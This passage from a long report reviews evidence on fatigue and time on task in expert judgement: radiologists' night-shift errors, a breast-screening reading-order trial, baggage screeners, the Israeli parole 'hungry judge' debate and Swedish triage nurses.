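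The study also doesn't account for shift length, so it treats 26 scans in a six-hour evening the same as 26 in a nine-hour day. The hospital found errors through corrected reports and a check of three random scans per radiologist per shift, so it caught only a fraction of them. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that very busy shifts probably contain more simple scans, which would make the true effect of volume larger than their estimate.

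An earlier analysis from the same group compared scans with and without errors. According to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, the odds of an error rose with shift volume. They also rose with the time the radiologist spent on the scan, probably because difficult scans take longer, and were 1.69 times as high at weekends. Radiology Business reports that a study of residents on call at Duke University Hospital also linked high-volume shifts to more discrepancies. Davenport, Ellis and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Work Hours, Caseload, Shift Type, and Experience*, found more discrepancies on traditional overnight call than under a "night float" system, in which residents work only nights for a week or more, though rates were low under both.

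### Tests with known answers

Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues measured accuracy directly in a series of experiments described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton. In the first, 20 radiologists and 20 residents looked for fractures in 60 bone X-ray cases, before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. Their area under the curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like d′, it does not depend on how readily the reader flags cases, so a stricter criterion alone would not explain the drop. Readers had become somewhat worse at telling broken bones from sound ones by the end of the day.

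Later experiments gave less clear results. Residents' scores for finding lung nodules on CT fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, but attending radiologists did not get significantly worse. In a test on CT scans of patients with multiple injuries, 20 radiologists who had just worked eight hours scored 0.944 or 0.945 for major fractures, practically the same as a rested comparison group. The rested group were different people from earlier studies, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

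A night shift seems to reduce accuracy more than a day's work does. Hanna led another experiment, in which five faculty radiologists and seven residents read 20 bone X-rays after a day shift and another set after a night shift. Their accuracy score fell from 0.926 after the day shift to 0.806 after the night shift. Aquino and colleagues report that average viewing time rose from 25 to 36 seconds per case, so the tired readers were not hurrying. Tired readers also took longer to first look at the fracture, and they spent less time looking at the fractures they missed than rested readers spent on the ones they missed. But the experiment had only 12 readers, and 15 of the 20 X-rays showed a fracture, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

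In *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024) gave 23 residents general mental tests. After night shifts, the residents were slower on a reaction task and worse at reasoning, but not significantly worse on the four other tests, two of which measured memory. Night shifts were also 2.4 hours longer than day shifts, and residents handled 6.6 scans an hour at night against 3.1 during the day, so the workload could explain the results as easily as working at night.

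### Hospitals where nights were no worse

In Nottingham, the hour made no significant difference to residents' discrepancy rate, which was about 15% before two in the morning and 14% after. After the first hour, the rate was lowest between three and five, when the body clock should have made residents least alert. But the study was small, with only 56 discrepancies serious enough to alter treatment, and could not have ruled out a rise of a third in the second half of the night.

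The clearest counterexample to accuracy falling at night or late in a shift comes from Shanghai. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of the day reports and 21.9% of the night reports, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten of the 14 juniors had a lower correction rate at night. The rate was also lower in the second part of a shift than in the first, falling from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

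Rest and a lighter workload at night may partly explain why the radiologists' performance did not decline. The juniors read 20.2 reports an hour at night, compared with 26.1 by day, and 10.3 an hour after 2 a.m. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours, with 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 after it.

A more serious problem is that senior radiologists in Shanghai review reports during their own emergency shifts, so a tired junior's night work goes to a senior who may be just as tired. A fall in corrections at four in the morning could mean better reports or a laxer check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some changes of style may have been counted as corrections. The American and British hospitals that leave the check until morning can usually give it to a less tired radiologist. The Shanghai correction rates are therefore weak evidence that the juniors did not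 get worse at night, though this doesn't prove that they did.

Aquino and colleagues describe a similarly puzzling result from children's hospitals. Sammer and colleagues analyzed "learning opportunities", the cases that radiologists identify for discussion with colleagues. The rate was highest for reports dictated between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. and lowest between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., although the volume per radiologist was highest overnight. The radiologists who work nights may be those who cope with them best, since many American children's hospitals employ dedicated overnight staff and people who dislike nights tend to leave. Or colleagues may submit fewer night cases for discussion.

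### How many extra errors?

Among the fellows Patel and colleagues studied, the error rate was 52% higher at night than during the day. In absolute terms, this was one extra error per 100 scans. The table shows both measures.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Relative increase | Extra errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: day, night | 2.0% | 3.0% | 52% | 10 |
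| Patel and colleagues: first, second half of night | 2.5% | 3.7% | 47% | 12 |
| Ruutiainen and colleagues: first ten hours, last two | 0.8% | 1.9% | 138% | 11 |
| Zhou and colleagues: advanced scans, day, overnight | 0.15% | 0.23% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues: common scans, day, overnight | 0.13% | 0.14% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Ivanovic and colleagues: up to 26 scans, more than 26 | 0.16% | 0.26% | 62% | 1 |

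Several of the relative increases are close to 50%, but the absolute increases differ more than a hundredfold. Much of that difference must come from how hard the checkers looked and what they counted. If checkers catch only half of all errors at every hour, the true number of extra errors is twice the recorded number, but the relative increase is unaffected. If they also count harmless rewording at every hour, the number of extra errors stays the same, but the relative increase looks smaller than it is. This could hide a real change in the Shanghai figures, where almost a quarter of reports were corrected.

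The absolute number of extra errors is the most useful figure for hospital planning. If Patel's fellows had kept to their daytime error rate at night, they would have made about 158 errors on the night scans instead of 240. The difference amounts to roughly 20 extra errors a year that affected a patient's care, at one hospital and for one kind of scan. Most would have been found in the morning, but a patient with a missed bleed may not be able to wait that long.

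### The argument over limits

Frank Lexa of the American College of Radiology's leadership institute has proposed national rules that would limit shifts to ten hours and cap the number of scans read per hour according to scan type, Health Imaging reports in *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*. Ivanovic and colleagues note that other countries already have hourly guidance. The Royal College of Radiologists in Britain recommended in 2012 that radiologists read at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two complex ones, and its Japanese counterpart set the figure at four in 2022.

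Robert Alexander, Stephen Waite and colleagues replied in the journal *Radiology* in 2022 that the evidence does not support fixed limits on speed or hours. Their co-authors included Krupinski, whose experiments had shown that accuracy can fall after a day's work. They agreed that heavier loads and longer shifts must harm accuracy at some point, but argued that nobody knows where that point is and that arbitrary limits may do more harm than no limits.

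Alexander and colleagues base part of their case on lawsuits. In 2020 a lawyer attacked a radiologist for spending about half a second on each image of a CT examination. They estimate that a typical private radiologist who read only body CT would have to read 34 scans a day, at roughly 679 images each, which leaves about one second per image before any interruption. Reading that fast is therefore normal practice. Experts also tend to be quicker and more accurate than trainees, so speed alone does not prove carelessness. This argument is strong against a minimum time per image but much weaker against a limit on shift length, which doesn't dictate how fast anyone reads.

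They also argue that radiologists differ too much for one rule, noting that 10 of Patel's 32 fellows had lower error rates at night than by day. But an average fellow read only about 70 daytime scans and would have made one or two errors on them. With numbers that small, about nine of the 32 would have appeared better at night by chance if each had read the same number of scans and had exactly the group's average day and night error rates. The result of ten is therefore not evidence that some fellows are less affected by night work than others.

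Their evidence on speed is stronger, mainly because the opposing evidence is so limited. In one experiment, radiologists reading at twice their usual pace averaged 3.2 major misses in 12 scans, compared with 1.2 at their normal pace. Only five radiologists took part, and one did better when reading faster. In a laboratory search task, forcing people to slow down did not reduce their misses.

Caps on workload are hard to apply in practice. With a fixed number of scans and staff, capping scans per hour makes the day longer, and capping both scans and hours leaves some patients without a report. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* found that on-call work at one hospital had quadrupled in 15 years without any increase in staff. It is also unclear what to cap. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training*, a European document, notes that sites calculate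 workload very differently and that no standard measure exists. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift, which is far below what the Japanese guidance allows over a nine-hour day, and the error rates in their study rise gradually, with no obvious threshold at 26. Alexander and colleagues also mention the risk that managers could employ fewer radiologists if AI took over part of the reading.

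If the lack of a precise threshold rules out a new limit, it also counts against the existing 12-hour night shift, which has no better scientific basis than a ten-hour one. The data from Ruutiainen and colleagues and from the shorter shifts that Itri and colleagues studied give some reason to prefer ten hours, though both studies come from the same small group of researchers.

Alexander and colleagues have the stronger argument on caps per scan or per hour, but their case is weaker on very long nights. Hospitals could make some changes without an exact threshold. They could hold non-urgent scans until daytime, as Aquino and colleagues recommend, especially advanced scans, for which Zhou and colleagues found the largest difference between day and night. They could also overlap shifts so that a colleague can cover breaks and the last hours.

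Better evidence would come from randomly assigning radiologists or hospitals to different schedules and having fresh readers check the results. In 2019 Taylor-Phillips and Stinton knew of only one prospective study of fatigue in medical imaging, a large randomised trial in breast screening.

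## Time on task in English breast screening

A trial in the English breast screening service tested a remedy for the vigilance decrement, which researchers first noticed in the Second World War. Concern about the decrement also led to several rules on compulsory breaks.

### From radar watches to break rules

British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Despite good training and strong motivation, they missed blips more and more often as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies. According to a 1944 Royal Air Force report, the decline began after 30 minutes for crews searching for submarines and 45 minutes for crews searching for aircraft. The report did not include the number of operators and gave few details of its methods.

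The air force wanted to know how long people should stay on watch, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move in small steps for two hours and reported when it jumped two steps at once. They detected fewer of these jumps after the first half hour, and Mackworth recommended a 30-minute limit for work that needs constant vigilance. He also found that breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines improved performance.

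European airports have a stricter limit. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, which is still in force, cabin baggage screeners normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stay off the images for at least 10. The limit applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that the limit did not originate in research on X-ray images. Citing an airport security expert, they say it probably came from vigilance research.

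The rule for cervical screening was looser. NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Laboratory Organisation* (2003) told English laboratories to give staff a 20-minute break after at most two hours at the microscope, and to limit microscope work to four or five hours a day. It also recommended pauses of a few seconds every 10 to 15 minutes. The guide gives the vigilance decrement as a reason, but the experiments it cites dealt mainly with tiredness, discomfort and working speed, so they were weak evidence that screeners miss more abnormal cells without a break. *Cervical screening laboratory HPV testing and cytology services* (2019) has since replaced the guide.

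Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, note that European guidelines from 2006, based mainly on expert opinion, said radiologists' performance declines after 30 to 40 minutes. At 20 to 30 seconds a case, that means batches of no more than 120 women.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a medical database held 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four from real workplaces. The 1944 report was one of the four. Another followed 16 radar operators whose live traffic included simulated aircraft, and their performance did not decline.

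### Reversing the order for one reader

When the trial began, the English programme invited women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two readers examined each woman's images and decided whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a group settled disagreements. The images came in batches of about 35 women, and both readers normally worked through a batch in the same order, so if their attention faded towards the end, both would be less attentive to the same women's images.

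A pilot study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), examined four years of records from seven readers at one centre. The recall rate, the share of women called back, was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, which suggests that recall decisions changed during a session. The sample was too small to show any effect on cancer detection.

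Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed an inexpensive remedy in which one of the two readers views the batch in reverse order, so that each is fresh for the cases the other reads last. The fresh reader would flag some cancers that the tired one missed, the two would disagree more often, and arbitrating those disagreements would find some of the missed cancers.

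When a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements. In the intervention group, one reader went forwards and the other backwards, and either reader could be the one going backwards. In the control group, both went forwards or both went backwards. Having both readers go backwards in some control batches kept them blind to the trial group, because otherwise they would have known that any reversed batch belonged to the intervention.

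The trial covered 46 centres and 360 readers, about half of them radiologists and most of the rest specially trained radiographers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported these results:

| | Opposite order (596,642 women) | Same order (597,505 women) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
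| Cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no difference to any of the three outcomes. The team had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), and the confidence interval for cancer detection excludes a difference that large. The result was the same for the first and last five cases in a batch, for batches that both readers read later in the day, and for the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

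The intervention could have failed even if readers' performance does decline over a batch. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, about when Mackworth's observers began to perform worse. Readers also departed from the assigned order or another part of the protocol for 13% of the women in the intervention group. So the team looked at how individual first readers changed within a batch. Readers detected cancer as often at the 40th case as at the first, but their recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

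This is puzzling because, if readers recall more women at the start of a batch, reversing the order for one reader might be expected to change how often the pair disagree. The team's explanation is that readers differ in what they find suspicious, so two readers at the start of the same batch will often pick out different women.

### Two hundred cases without a break

In practice, many readers read several batches in a row. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined these batches using the time stamp on every decision, and counted a break whenever a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes. It covered 1,069,566 women and all 360 readers, but used only the first reader's decisions, which no other reader's opinion could have influenced.

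The team also had three years of follow-up. Screening had found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 had a cancer that was found later through symptoms. Without the second group, a cancer that both readers missed would have counted as a correct pass. Some of the later cancers will have grown after the screening, so not all of them were missed by the readers.

| Cases since the last break | Recall rate | Mean reading time |
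|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Nearly half of the fall in recalls came in the first 40 cases. Neither cancer detection nor sensitivity changed significantly. The median case took 36 seconds, so 200 cases took most readers about two hours.

The finding on cancer detection is weaker than it first looks, because the data fit no decline but also fit a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detection by the 200th case. The odds changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, or 40 such steps, 0.998 compounds to 0.92 and the bottom of the interval to 0.79. Over the first 40 cases, the fall is only 5% even at the bottom of the interval.

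Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that a programme screening 2 million women would make 28,400 more unnecessary recalls at the rate seen at the start of a reading session than at the rate for the 200th case. No programme could avoid that many, because some cases must be read early in a session. The rates are also for individual readers' decisions, before arbitration removes some of the recalls.

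### Ruling out other explanations

The readers chose how long to work, so the falling recall rate could have had causes other than time on task.

Recalls and reading times fell over the course of a batch whether readers worked forwards or backwards. If recalls had fallen because women with early appointments had more suspicious mammograms, recalls should have risen in the reversed batches, where those mammograms were read last.

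The readers who worked longest might also have differed from the rest. Suppose one reader always recalls 6% of women and stops after 40 cases, while another always recalls 3% and carries on to 150. Their average recall rate falls from 4.5% at the 20th case to 3% at the 100th, although neither reader has changed. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a minimum length, so the early and late cases came from the same sessions. Recall rate and reading time still fell at every minimum they tried.

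The definition of a break was also a guess, since twenty minutes without a decision might mean a rest, a clinic appointment or a meeting. The team tried gaps of 10, 60, 180 and 480 minutes and found the same pattern each time. A short break seems to undo only part of the fall in recall rate. After at least eight hours away from reading, readers started by recalling 5% of women and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When shorter breaks counted as well, the rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

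None of these checks accounts for readers choosing when to stop. A reader who felt her attention slipping could stop after 60 cases, and any mistakes she would have made on the next 60 never entered the data. Readers who reached the 150th case presumably felt able to continue that day. Comparing early and late cases within long sessions does not solve this problem, because the readers chose to make those sessions long.

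### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Specificity rose with time on task, while sensitivity held roughly steady and d′ did not change. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved, which is true in the sense that specificity rose. But the unchanged d′ means that the readers had only raised their criterion and had not become better at telling cancers from normal tissue. The false-alarm rate stayed above 3%, so the problem with very rare false alarms does not arise here.

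To explain why the readers also sped up, the team borrowed a model of visual search from the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert. In this model, a person looks at one part of an image after another, decides whether each contains a target, and stops on reaching a quitting threshold. When targets are rare, people need more evidence to decide that a part contains a target, and they also quit sooner. The team proposes that time on task has the same two effects, which would account for both fewer recalls and faster reading.

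A shorter search with a stricter criterion should miss some cancers, but the team suggests two reasons why it might miss few. English readers may recall women so readily at the start of a session that, as they become stricter, they first stop recalling those with minimal signs, who rarely have cancer. Experienced readers can also tell much about a mammogram within a quarter of a second, and this first impression may guide the rest of the search well enough that shortening it has little effect on detection. Both are plausible, but the analysis tested neither, and the team accepts that there could be other explanations.

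### The Norwegian readings

Norway's screening data are less reassuring. Backmann and colleagues analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings that 148 radiologists made between 2012 and 2018, covering 610,104 women. They counted 15 minutes without a decision as a break. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more sends the case to a discussion between radiologists, so a false positive in these data often means an extra discussion and no recall.

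In the table below, d′ and the criterion follow from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| Position in batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 5.4% | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 3.8 | 4.6% | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 3.6 | 3.9% | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

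Readers' skill barely changed while their criterion for flagging a case rose steadily, the pattern the English team describes. In Norway, though, the stricter criterion led readers to miss some cancers. At the 200th case, a reader raised 15 fewer false positives per 1,000 women than at the 10th and flagged 0.4 fewer cancers, or nearly 40 false positives avoided for each cancer missed. The second reader would catch some of those cancers, but may be just as far into a batch.

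Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English and Norwegian readers work at different points on the same kind of trade-off. English readers found more cancers per 1,000 women and took longer over each case, so they may have had more room to become stricter. The researchers caution that the two countries also differ in their populations and screening intervals (Norway screens women every two years).

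The two studies may also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Norway, radiologists flagged 10% fewer cancers at the 200th case than at the 10th, and the English estimate implies a fall of about 8% over 200 cases. The Norwegian team had 12,464 readings in which a radiologist correctly flagged a cancer. The English analysis, with one reader per woman, had at most 8,761, which made a small decline harder to distinguish from chance.

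The Norwegian figures also have problems. Backmann and colleagues did not include cancers that appeared between screenings, so they counted a miss only when the other reader had flagged the case. Without reversed batches, they could not rule out differences between early and late cases, and such differences certainly existed. When waiting times were long, radiographers or the first reader sometimes warned the next reader about a suspicious case, and that reader looked at it first. Readers flagged a cancer in 48 of every 1,000 cases that they read singly, about 11 times the overall rate.

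Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three cases of each batch out of their model. This excludes the warned cases, but the rest of the batch still contains fewer cancers because it has lost its most suspicious cases. Rarity alone makes people stricter about reporting a possible cancer. Part of the Norwegian decline may come from this sorting, which some screening programmes now do deliberately with AI risk scores.

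### Baggage screeners at a busy airport

In baggage screening, the pace depends partly on the passengers. A national aviation authority allowed Buser and colleagues to suspend the 20-minute limit on screening sessions at one international airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and analysed 22 screeners in the longer sessions and 19 in the usual ones. The airport's software inserts fake weapons and other banned items into the X-ray images, so the researchers knew how many the screeners should have found.

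Screeners with long sessions found 85.5% of the fake threats, and those with short sessions found 85.7%. But the study did not really compare 60 minutes with 20, because the long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. Screeners in that group could stop whenever they felt tired, and other demands often interrupted them.

Within the long sessions, the hit rate held steady when images arrived at a low or average rate, but fell over time when they arrived at a high rate. The screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. Apart from the fake threats, Buser and colleagues had no record of which bags contained banned items, so they could not tell whether the screeners had become less able to detect threats or only needed more evidence before flagging a bag. In an earlier field study that they describe, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute found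 94% of fake threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

Heavy loads affected only 15% of images at this airport, and differences between individual screeners mattered much more than time or workload. Most screeners found it hard to continue after 30 to 40 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest introducing sessions of that length first in quiet remote rooms like the one they studied, and at the checkpoint only after further trials.

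### Compulsory breaks or a free choice

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that breast screening programmes let readers work through several batches in a row, up to 200 women, and choose their own breaks. The English data are a good reason not to force a break every 20 or 30 minutes, since readers recall healthy women most often just after a break. But they don't justify requiring 200 cases at a stretch, because the readers who did that many chose to continue. Breaks also rest the eyes and muscles, which was the better-supported part of the old cervical guidance.

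The English readers could set their own pace, which probably explains much of the difference from Mackworth's clock. A mammogram stays in view, unlike the jump of his pointer. The readers were also specialists who each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Reviewers with a queue to clear by a deadline are more like the baggage screeners at busy times. Reviewers may also stay accurate for less time when the images are harder. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a study of English readers on test sets of quick MRI scans, found that accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50.

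These findings concern only time on task. The English trial did not record how long readers had slept, how many hours they had been on duty or what other work they had done that day, and the Norwegian study excluded readings made between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. A reader could easily have reached the 200th case before lunch after a good night's sleep. If two hours of continuous reading has little effect on a specialist's skill, lost sleep and the body clock become likelier causes of the extra errors on radiologists' night shifts. But night radiologists read different scans from those in the two breast screening studies, and under more pressure.

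## Repeated judgements by triage nurses, parole judges and emergency physicians

A radiologist searches an image for signs of disease, but parole judges, emergency doctors and triage nurses (who decide how urgently patients need care) weigh a whole case and choose between outcomes, as claims officers do. Often no later test shows whether they were right. Research on these jobs has mostly looked for decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions pushes later ones towards easy or default choices. In signal detection terms, the hypothesis predicts a change of criterion, like the falling recall rate in English breast screening, and has little bearing on whether people get worse at telling cases apart.

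### Parole rulings between meals

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), an analysis of 1,112 rulings that eight judges in Israel made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most cases were requests for parole, and the rest were requests to change its terms or the conditions of imprisonment. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions.

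The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started each session at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal. The pattern remained after controlling for the severity of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and the presence of a rehabilitation plan. All eight judges were more likely to favour a prisoner at the start of a session than at the end.

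Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges grew mentally tired and fell back on the status quo, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. Refusing does seem to have been easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. But the study did not measure tiredness or hunger, and a meal break provides both food and rest. Nearly half of the rulings counted as refusals were postponements to a later hearing, usually about a month away, so some of the harshness at the end of a session may have come from judges wanting more time.

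Legal writers often cite the finding when they argue for AI in the courts, and researchers have since run experiments with parole decisions to test how people use AI advice.

### Lawyers, lunch and long cases

The finding counts as evidence of fatigue only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited where they could not follow the hearings, and the judge chose when to break without knowing what the next cases were.

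Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disagreed in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They obtained data on 227 more decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including three attorneys and a parole judge. They concluded that the order of cases was not random, because boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners are less likely to win parole, so the success rate would fall towards each break even if the judge never tired.

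Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say how much of it persisted.

Glöckner objects mainly to the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested the idea that mental effort depletes self-control, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. A day of parole hearings may be more draining than a laboratory task, but the difference between the two effects is very large.

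He then simulated a judge who makes no errors, hears cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to fit, she takes her break first. Favourable rulings take longer, so she tends to postpone them until after the meal. Quick refusals fill the end of one session, and the postponed cases raise the success rate at the start of the next. The simulated success rate fell almost to zero, much as the real one did.

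His worked example probably overstates the effect of this mechanism. With five minutes left in the session, 12% of favourable cases would be short enough to finish, against 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all rulings were favourable, only about 13% of the cases started at that point would be. But the 12% and 46% figures correspond to a standard deviation in case length of about two minutes, and Danziger and colleagues reported about five. With the wider spread, about a quarter of the cases started then would be favourable.

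The simulation also assumes that the judge can roughly guess how long the next case will take. Without that assumption, the decline disappeared, but a drop of roughly 15% returned when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the 2011 graph had done, and let neighbouring rulings resemble each other slightly.

Newer data suggest that the decline was real but about half as steep. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected 804 further rulings from the same setting. The parole rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as judges heard more cases after a break. The decline did not depend on whether the prisoner had a lawyer. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were managing their time in the way he describes. They think the drop may be smaller because they kept the final cases of each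 session.

Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so this is not an independent replication. The two papers also differ somewhat on how cases were ordered. The 2011 paper attributes the order to when lawyers arrived, while the 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late.

Neither study can show which rulings were correct. Meier and colleagues find that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison, which suggests that a refusal caused by a late slot did some harm. But this is an effect of release, and doesn't show whether judges became worse at telling good candidates from bad ones.

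### A plan fixed before the data

One problem with research on decision fatigue is that almost any trend over a day can be interpreted as evidence of it. If nurses send more patients to hospital in the afternoon, a researcher can say they are making the safe choice, or the effortless one if they send fewer. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tried to rule out such flexible interpretation. They developed their methods on 203,100 earlier judgements, and a journal accepted their detailed plan in May 2024, before they had access to the data for the real test.

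Those data came from 1177, a Swedish telephone service where specialist nurses advise callers and rate how urgently they need to see someone in person, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The new sample covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. A nurse on a normal shift takes about 21 calls, most of them under ten minutes long, with little time in between. Calls reach the nurses in a nearly random order, so nurses cannot save the easy ones for the end of the day.

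The main comparison uses the hours on weekday afternoons when two shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups drew callers from the same pool at the same time, so any difference in their ratings should come from the nurses. A second comparison covers busy runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

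Andersson and colleagues took their two hypotheses from an economic theory of attention. In this theory, a tired person finds it harder to gather information, so she should ask fewer questions and rely more on what she already expects. The first hypothesis was that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating each nurse most often gave to that type of call, such as chest pain. The second was that they would give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending the patient to be seen is the safe choice for a nurse who has not asked enough to rule out something serious.

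They judged each result with a Bayes factor, which here measures how many times more likely the data are if there is no difference than if there is an effect in the predicted direction. The table gives these factors.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
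| | Personal default | Odds 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Before against after a break | Urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |
| | Personal default | Odds 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |

All four factors are above 22, and both estimates around breaks are in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. The nurses also consulted colleagues or outside experts about as often when tired as when fresh.

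The Bayes factors are less decisive than they look because they depend on which effects the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Andersson and colleagues allowed for a very broad range, in which an effect of ten points on the urgency scale was quite believable, although the scale spans only four points. A range that broad makes it easy for the Bayes factor to favour "no difference". In the overlap, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher, which is significant in an ordinary one-sided test (p of about 0.03). If the range had centred on effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study aimed to detect, the Bayes factor for that test would be close to 1 and would favour neither side.

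The intervals are a better guide. They mostly exclude a rise in urgency of more than 0.1 standard deviations, which is half the size the study aimed to detect. The data are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of six hours' work, but they do not rule out a very small one.

### What the clock would have suggested

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. A researcher who used time of day as a measure of tiredness would have wrongly reported that tired nurses were over 40% more likely to give that rating.

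But the callers also change over the day, as probably happens when local health centres close. Among nurses who took calls at the same hour, the difference between tired and fresh ones almost vanished. This is the reason to distrust studies that judge fatigue only by the time of day, including some of those on night radiology.

The study has limits that matter for case review. It measures changes in judgement but has no correct answers to check the ratings against. A tired nurse who rated some serious calls too low and some trivial ones too high would leave the average unchanged. Nurses also use software that takes them through a list of symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. The researchers also had to infer shifts and breaks from gaps between calls.

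The main comparison is between two day shifts, so it provides no evidence about the body clock or the last hours of a long night shift. The study also did not measure how tired the nurses felt.

### Eighty-two studies and two million clinic visits

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider medical literature in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* and found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the tests for decision fatigue gave a significant result, and these results covered decisions about diagnosis, medical tests, prescriptions and treatment.

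That is far more than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so something does change over a working day. But counting significant results doesn't show what changes, because a shifting mix of patients would also produce them, and journals may be less likely to publish studies without significant results. Maier and colleagues complain that researchers define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly.

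*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi et al., 2026) examined 2,012,297 visits by soldiers to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics between 2015 and 2019, including only days on which a doctor saw at least 20 patients. The table shows how often visits led to each decision at four times of day.

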